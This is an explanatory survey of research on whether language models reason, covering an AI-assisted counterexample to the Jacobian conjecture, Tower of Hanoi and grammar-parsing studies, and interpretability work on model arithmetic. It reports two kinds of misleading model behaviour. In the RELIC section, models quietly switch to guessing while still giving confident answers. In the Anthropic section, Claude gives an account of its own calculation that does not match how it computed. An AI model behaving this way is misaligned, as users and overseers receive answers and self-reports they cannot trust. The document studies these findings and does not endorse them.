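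In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle. It reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the formula. The formula can be reversed near every point, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

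Anyone who knows some algebra can check the counterexample in a few minutes, but Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why the model is very unlikely to have found it by trying formulas until one worked. For a typical formula of this size to be a counterexample, more than 1,300 separate quantities would all have to be zero, while each of its three parts has only 120 numbers to adjust.

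Mathematicians have since found a simpler way to understand the example. Suppose we know only the product ABC of three expressions A, B and C. We can split it into a single expression and a pair in three ways (A and BC, B and AC, or C and AB), so three different starting points can lead to the same product. If we change one of these splits slightly, we can still tell which expression was the single one, so the multiplication can be reversed locally. Tao shows that this idea can be fitted into ordinary three-dimensional space, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. This account came after the discovery, so we can't use it to learn how the model found the formula.

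*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (John D. Cook's blog, 2026) reports that Claude was asked, shortly after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This reply is weak evidence that the answer was missing from the training data, since models can fail to recall things they have seen. Much better evidence is that no mathematician seems to have known of a counterexample.

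Both results were new to everyone, but it is less clear whether they needed new methods. Multiplying expressions and disproving a general claim by finding an exception are both ancient techniques. The Jacobian example is at least a new combination of known ideas, and people could reasonably disagree about whether such a surprising combination counts as a new method.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suggested in an interview with Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In this account, the text a model writes before answering makes it more likely to produce something that resembles the reasoning in its training examples. The model can then combine pieces of this text into a plausible result,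 which people or software can check. Kambhampati thinks that most of the time the model probably hasn't learned the general algorithm.

Models couldn't have solved either problem by only retrieving exact answers. But Kambhampati's hypothesis allows for new combinations, so it is consistent with these discoveries. Kambhampati doesn't dispute them, and responded to the unit distance result by saying "We are in wondrous times." The hypothesis also explains why models do so well in mathematics and programming, where there are plenty of worked examples and developers can check answers automatically during training.

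The idea of stitching pieces together is harder to apply to a long proof, because a proof fails if one essential step is wrong, and the pieces have to fit a problem that nobody had solved. If Bubeck is right that the model had no outside checker, it must have arranged the pieces correctly by itself. Training on checked answers could have made it good at this, but a process that reliably selects pieces and joins them into valid arguments is close to what many people mean by reasoning.

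The retrieval hypothesis needs a measure of how different a problem can be from the training data and still be solved by retrieval. Without one, its defenders could describe any success as retrieval from something similar enough, and no discovery could count against it. The same description would fit much of what human mathematicians do with the papers they have read.

Developers could test whether a model depends on having seen similar problems by training it without any documents about a technique and checking whether it still solves problems that need that technique. They could also compare its performance on equally hard problems, some with many similar problems in the literature and some with few. Kambhampati's view suggests that models should do much worse on the second group, while someone who thinks that models have learned general methods would expect a smaller difference.

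The study of training documents is consistent with both views. Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on documents containing similar procedures, and concluded that this is unlike retrieval. Kambhampati could describe the same finding as approximate retrieval of procedures. The two sides may agree about much of what the models do, and disagree mainly about whether to call it reasoning.

### Is novelty part of what reasoning is?

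Reasoning doesn't require a result that is new to the world. Suppose a student who has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers works one out alone. The student has clearly reasoned, even if the proof is the same as Euclid's, which is more than two thousand years old.

Reasoning doesn't seem to require a problem that is new to the reasoner. Someone who remembers that 347 + 285 is 632 can still add the columns to make sure. If novelty were required, a model that always added by columns would stop reasoning about this sum once its developers put the answer in the training data, even if it kept calculating in the same way. Novelty is more plausibly evidence of reasoning, because when a problem is new, we can rule out that the answer came from memory.

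Someone who accepts the behavioral criterion could reply that these examples rely on information about how the student found the proof, which the criterion ignores because it counts only answers. A stored list of proofs would do as well as the student on familiar theorems, so the criterion would have to treat the two alike. Requiring new problems seems to be the obvious way to exclude the list.

This is a good reason to test systems on new problems, but it doesn't make the behavioral criterion an adequate definition of reasoning. Whether a problem is new depends on what the system has encountered before, so a criterion that requires novelty is no longer based only on answers. It also wouldn't exclude Block's table, which contains replies even to remarks that nobody has ever made.

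The algorithmic and mechanistic criteria already exclude lookup, so their definitions don't have to require new problems. A lucky guess about a completely new problem is not reasoning by either criterion.

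## Tests of whether a model can carry out a known algorithm

A familiar kind of problem can still rule out a memorized answer if it is long enough. Someone who knows the school method for addition can add two 60-digit numbers as well as two 3-digit ones, given enough patience and paper, but someone who has only memorized short sums can't. Researchers can therefore test a model on longer and longer versions of a task with a known procedure and see where its answers go wrong. The results are behavioral evidence about the algorithmic criterion.

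In *Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of this kind, Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues examined the limits of transformers on tasks that combine many steps. They argued that a small chance of error at each step accumulates, so a long enough answer will almost certainly contain a mistake. Two years later, a study from Apple drew wide attention to the question.

### The Illusion of Thinking

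In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution solves smaller versions of the same puzzle. To move ten disks, a solver moves the top nine to the spare peg, the largest to the target peg, and then the nine onto the largest. Moving nine disks means moving eight twice, and so on down to one. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 and ten need 1,023.

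Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave language models this puzzle and three others:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
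| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and failed any solution that contained an illegal one. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

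On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and wrote less. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored almost zero. This happened at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi and at only three pairs in River Crossing, where Claude made its first mistake as early as the fourth move.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, although most of the models were far below their token limits. A model working through every step should need more text for a longer puzzle.

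In the other experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Following instructions should be easier than working out a solution, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They concluded that the models had trouble executing logical steps as well as discovering a strategy.

This is good evidence for Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm specifies every move. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in that prompt was a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution.

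### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of making *t* moves without an error is *pᵗ*. For ten disks at 99.9% accuracy per move, that is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. At 99.99% accuracy it is about 90%. The table shows the chance of a flawless solution for different numbers of disks:

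| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

In the 99% column, the model makes mistakes at the same low rate throughout, but its success at the puzzle falls sharply between five and eight disks because each added disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. A sharp collapse is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks the algorithm.

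A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain Apple's results, however. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If "almost every time" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, but it scored close to zero. River Crossing fits even less well, since a model with only 90% accuracy per move would still make 11 correct moves in a row nearly a third of the time.

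Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with 10. In the standard solution, the first 1,023 moves for 12 disks are the complete solution for 10 disks, so Claude was failing at moves it could make correctly in a smaller puzzle. One or two such runs could be chance, but the pattern suggests that its error rate depended on the size of the whole task as well as on the individual move.

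Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the collapse. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, its accuracy still collapsed. It did slightly worse at Tower of Hanoi, failing at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of puzzles with random sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not slips in general, because a model's most likely token can be wrong.

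### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the results reflected flaws in the experiments' design.

One objection was that the models failed because they reached their output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a solution for 12 disks but not 13. But Lawsen concedes that most of the models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

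Models do stop early, but that doesn't explain Apple's data. If a model had only stopped early, the moves it listed would all have been correct, but the simulator found illegal ones. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a later version of the paper.

Lawsen was clearly right about another flaw. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Their main result still holds because the models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

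Lawsen's most interesting objection is that typing out moves is a poor test of understanding. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, but the models usually produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, though the result is easy to believe.

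Such a program shows that the model can state the algorithm, which a computer can then execute. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could produce one without understanding the problem. They compare Lawsen's test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the test is meant to measure execution. But few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude from a programmer's mistake that they didn't know the algorithm.

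### Executing a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to settle the dispute by separating planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models Apple tested must have had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves. This is plausible but not certain, since a model might instead have memorized the opening moves from published solutions.

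Their own experiment needs no planning. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn when they had to answer without writing any steps. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

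Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula *pᵗ* doesn't allow for. The length of the text was one cause, and earlier errors were another. When Sinha and colleagues inserted more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. A model trained to continue text may produce more errors after a history full of them because that is the likely continuation. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models didn't show this effect, so it may not explain the failures of the reasoning models Apple tested.

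Models could carry out far more steps when they wrote them out. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn and still get the right total at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could do at most six. With one, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula *pᵗ*, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. Its 2,176 steps are more than twice the number of moves the ten-disk puzzle requires, though adding numbers is a different task from moving disks.

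Breaking up the task helps even more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give only the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed the new position to the next call.

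The program also asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If there is only one competing wrong answer and errors are independent, the chance that the right answer wins by *k* votes is:

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion times, so the chance of a flawless million-move solution is about 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be practically zero. In the actual run, errors were not fully independent and one difficult move needed 18 rounds, but the final solution contained no mistakes.

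Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues found that when the model saw only one position at a time, its error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that much of the trouble in Apple's experiment came from keeping track of a long sequence in one text. The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini can execute the whole algorithm alone, because the surrounding program repeated the steps, stored the position and corrected mistakes, so at most the model and program together satisfy the algorithmic criterion.

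A model can make a wrong move because it misapplies the strategy or because it applies the strategy correctly to a position it has recorded wrongly. *LEAD* (2026) makes these errors distinguishable by putting the optimal strategy in the prompt and requiring the model to write the new position after every move. In Apple's format, the model had to give only its moves, so the simulator could identify the first illegal move but not which kind of error caused it.

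### Switching from an algorithm to a guess

Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University published a similar study, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as Apple's. *RELIC* gave models a made-up grammar and asked whether the grammar could generate a particular string of symbols. For example, a grammar might state that a sentence is an A followed by a B, that A can be "t1", and that B can be "t2" or "t3". This grammar generates "t1 t2" but not "t2 t1". The study's grammars had up to several hundred rules, and its strings had up to 50 symbols.

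The answer is a single word, yes or no, so Lawsen's complaint about long lists of moves doesn't apply. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings. With the larger grammars, all the models, including o3 and o4-mini, fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. They also wrote less as the problems got harder. In the chains of thought that the researchers could read, models switched from identifying and applying an algorithm to using faulty heuristics and guesses. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting", since someone who saw only the final answer wouldn't notice the change.

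A model that gives up on the algorithm has stopped executing it, which differs from making a slip while executing it. But giving up may be sensible. Standard algorithms for this task take a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, that is about 62 million steps, far more than any model could write out. Failure on the largest problems is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the algorithm, though an honest answer would have been "I can't work this out" instead of yes or no.

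Later results are mixed on whether reasoning models write less as problems get harder. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on a set of simple algorithmic tasks, and the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the size of the problem, as it should if the model was working through every item. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 and three other models wrote several times more on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest but did much worse, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 84% to 6%. The tendency to write less didn't disappear with the models of 2025, though. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote less as difficulty rose on mathematics problems that they failed to solve.

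### Do current models still collapse?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. The article gives no scores to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to repeat the tests.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on three of Apple's four puzzles and six other tasks, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The strongest models were GPT-5 Pro, which produced valid solutions about 80% of the time overall, and Gemini 3 Pro, which did so more than 70% of the time. On most tasks, both kept succeeding at higher difficulty levels than the weaker models did, but average accuracy across the six models still dropped sharply between the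 third and fourth levels. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded.

Utsho and colleagues assume that as problems get harder, a model that reasons algorithmically should get worse gradually, while one that relies on heuristics should fail suddenly. But they also note that if each step has a fixed chance of success, the chance of solving Tower of Hanoi collapses as disks are added, because each disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. A model that knew the algorithm perfectly but made occasional slips would therefore also fail suddenly, and the test would misclassify it as relying on heuristics.

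All these retests used models older than GPT-5.5, so they don't contradict Bubeck. His claim is plausible, given how much further GPT-5 could execute a plan than earlier models. Kambhampati, who thinks models mostly retrieve and combine pieces of their training data, accepts that newer models get further. In his view, Apple had found the limit of the models' training and of their ability to follow steps, and later training has raised that limit unevenly. To test this, researchers could give a current model the algorithm for an invented puzzle and have the model carry out far more steps than in any example it is likely to have seen.

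### Knowing, executing and choosing

A model that writes a correct program for Tower of Hanoi can state the algorithm. By the algorithmic criterion, it reasons about the puzzle only if it uses the algorithm, because a lookup table could also store the text of the program.

Lawrence and Maasch's definition requires a model to use the algorithm perfectly. A more reasonable criterion would allow slips if they are rare on each step and don't become much more common merely because the puzzle has two more disks. GPT-4.1-mini came close to this standard when it was given one position at a time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not when it wrote out the whole solution. Linzen thinks people want AI to apply algorithms reliably whether or not they call it reasoning. That is a good reason to measure reliability, but it doesn't settle what the criterion for reasoning should be.

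A model can also fail to use an algorithm that it has learned and is able to execute. If o4-mini parses a small grammar step by step but guesses about a large one, then by the algorithmic criterion it reasoned only about the small one. The verdict applies to individual answers and may differ from one to the next. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt, as Apple did, removes the need to find a method, but the model may still stop following it partway through.

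Even a flawless solution doesn't show which algorithm a model used. The standard method for Tower of Hanoi breaks the puzzle into smaller ones, but a second method alternates between two kinds of move. Each odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same cyclic direction. Each even-numbered move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. If the direction is right for the number of disks, both methods produce the same 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

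## What models compute internally when they add and subtract

Different methods of adding can give identical answers, so researchers who want to know how a model adds examine its activations as well as its answers. They have done this most thoroughly for short problems, which a model can answer in a single pass without a chain of thought.

Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. It reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens and has to produce "158" as the next one. Because it outputs the whole answer at once, it can't write the digits one by one from right to left, as people do on paper.

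### Finding the circuit

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the components that do arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching. For example, they copied one component's output from a run on "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =". The component mattered if this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38.

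Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the activations at a single position and adds its own fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to those activations.

Only a few attention heads in Llama 3 8B mattered for arithmetic. Each copied information about one of the numbers or the operation to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then raised the score of the correct answer at that position. Probes could read the answer accurately only at that position and only from about the middle layer onward, which is consistent with this account.

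Nikankin and colleagues then measured the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit can produce alone. They replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages over many arithmetic problems, and divided the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token. They compared this ratio with the ratio for the whole model and the ratio when they averaged out every component:

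faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

The whole model's ratio is always 1 because the researchers used only problems the model solved. Suppose the ratio were 0.40 with everything averaged out and 0.976 with the circuit intact. Faithfulness would then be (0.976 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.96. These two ratios are invented, but 0.96 is the average faithfulness the researchers found across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

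This value is high, but it measures scores, not correct answers. In the invented example, another token still scores slightly higher than the correct answer, so the model would get the problem wrong. Faithfulness also shows only that the researchers have found the right components, since a circuit that contained a lookup table could be perfectly faithful.

### Neurons that follow partial rules

To learn how the circuit works, Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons. They needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers to keep faithfulness high. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations were not shared with the others.

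The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for different pairs of numbers and found many recognizable patterns. Some neurons responded when one of the numbers, or the answer, fell within a certain range. Others responded to a remainder, such as whether a number was even, or to a pattern of digits. Many of these neurons directly raised the scores of answers that matched their pattern. Neurons that responded to only one of the two numbers often supplied information to later layers instead.

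Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic. They counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic covered, so a matched neuron could still miss many cases. The researchers also devised the categories by looking at the patterns, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a model this way. They found no clear pattern in the unmatched neurons.

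### Working out 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues report that one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. They also mention a rule for problems whose first number is even, such as this one.

Two more rules illustrate how such neurons could single out the answer. The study found rules of both kinds, but does not report these two for this problem. The first is that a number ending in 6 minus a number ending in 8 ends in 8. Together with the range rule, this leaves 158, 168 and 178. The second uses remainders on division by 3. Since 226 leaves a remainder of 1 and 68 leaves 2, the answer must leave 2 (1 − 2 is −1, and adding 3 gives 2). Of the three candidates, only 158 leaves 2.

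The network doesn't eliminate candidates one at a time, however. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of many numbers, and the number with the highest total wins. If each of the three rules added one point, some of the scores would be:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
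| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only these three rules, losing any one would leave 158 tied with another number. A network with many overlapping rules can lose some and still get the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implement one type of heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that the heuristic covered, and by less on other problems. In another experiment, they switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a given problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. These results are good evidence that the neurons cause the answers, and that no single type of heuristic is responsible for them.

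Slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer a little less support. Nikankin and colleagues had expected that the model might fail on problems to which too few heuristics applied. They also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training. The heuristics developed gradually, and at every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The researchers found no sign that the model had first used another method and then abandoned it.

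### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 81% right, Pythia-6.9B 77% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%, so the task was not trivial for the two older models.

They found that a model's activations for a number *a* fit a shape they call a generalized helix. Part of the shape is a line, along which larger numbers lie farther out. The rest consists of circles, around which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. In symbols, the activations are approximately a fixed matrix times these nine quantities:

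*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To add two numbers on a circle, one can add their angles, like moving the hand of a clock forward. On the circle of 10, 36 is six tenths of the way around and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. All four circles work the same way:

| Numbers repeat every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Meaning |
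|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The last circle would be error-prone on its own, because neighboring numbers on it are less than 4 degrees apart and a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighboring numbers are on opposite sides of the circle of 2, which makes that error easy to avoid. The numbers 24 and 124 are at the same point on every circle, but at different points on the line.

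Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the "Clock" algorithm. It comes from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 reverse-engineered small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a circle with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13. Other researchers later found that some of these networks use a different method, nicknamed "Pizza", so a circular arrangement of numbers does not by itself show how a network adds them.

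To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then patched in activations for the original number. The real activations raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.3, and the nine-quantity approximation alone raised it by up to 7.2. An approximation of the same size made from powers of *a* raised it by only 3.1. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

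The researchers then traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copied the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 produced a helix for the sum, and later ones converted it into an answer.

But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact operation that turns the two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. There is strong causal evidence for the representations before and after the rotation, but the rotation remains a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

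### A rough total and an exact last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total at about 92, while the other added the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

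The last-digit path relies on a memorized table of single-digit sums, as most people's mental arithmetic does. When the researchers suppressed the signal that the first number ended in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the signal for the 9 instead, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 would lead one to expect 92, so the two paths don't fully explain these results.

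The component for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In one case it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 came out in 1995. Replacing it with the component for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the same parallel paths had produced the answer in that conversation. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own internal method for doing it.

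Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of its tools. Still, the division of labor is consistent with earlier work on other models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, feed-forward layers mainly estimated the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly computed remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even.

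### How the accounts fit together

Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with closely related versions of Llama. The first study described the computation in the two shared networks as a collection of heuristics, and the second described it as rotation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) places the studies in opposing camps, which it labels heuristic and algorithmic.

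The two descriptions overlap more than their labels suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J respond at regular intervals as the numbers or their sum increases, most often every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 can be described either as following a remainder rule or as detecting one position on the circle of 10.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct link between the two accounts. It reports 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a small arrow to the circle for its group, and the arrows combine to point at the sum's position on that circle. Switching off just the two neurons that handle odd and even sums made the model give more probability to neighboring wrong answers.

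Switching off all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer's feed-forward network reduced it only to 86%. So the layer's contribution to addition comes mostly from 0.2% of its neurons, which use the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

The same neurons also add months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, which made the model answer "February". Copying activations from the month questions into the addition problems made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because the month questions never involve a hundreds digit.

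*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats these findings as evidence of a single, general mechanism for decimal addition, which we can expect to work on unfamiliar examples. The results on months support this only in part. The model answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval was at most a year, and most of its mistakes were on questions that ran past December. When it named the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum in 63% of their tests, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

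The study covered only one model, and moving the sum on the circles changed the model's answers only when the signal was ten times as strong as usual. This suggests that other signals also influence the answer.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) examines whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. In three small Llama models, many of the same neurons were important for equations, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

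The overlap is good evidence of shared mechanisms, but the repairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the transferred activations came from a run that had already solved the same problem, in layers where a probe can often read the answer. The transfer may therefore have supplied the answer instead of fixing the calculation. Naganna and colleagues also found that only 54% of the shared neurons for addition, and 24% of those for subtraction, fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three formats.

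Models with periodic number representations may not all add in the same way. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), such representations appear in language models generally, but models that share them can differ in how usable the information is. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that store a three-digit number as one token. This looks more like column addition. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes finding a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

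### Longer sums and carrying

Most of these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and answers that fit in a single token. With longer sums, a model has to write the answer in several tokens, from left to right, so it has to compute whether to carry into a column before writing any of the digits to its right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which they gave sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, which they call carry potential:

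carry potential = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, *r*₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding the carry potential down gives the correct carry. In 347 + 252, the carry potential for the hundreds column is 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so nothing carries. In 347 + 253, it is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1, so 1 carries. If the model's estimate for the first sum is slightly too high, it may answer 699 instead of 599.

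This would explain why many of the model's wrong digits were off by one. Wen and colleagues also found that activations changed smoothly with the carry potential, and that errors clustered where the representations of neighboring digits met. Much of this evidence comes from probes and maps of the last layer, which don't show that the model uses the quantity to choose its digits.

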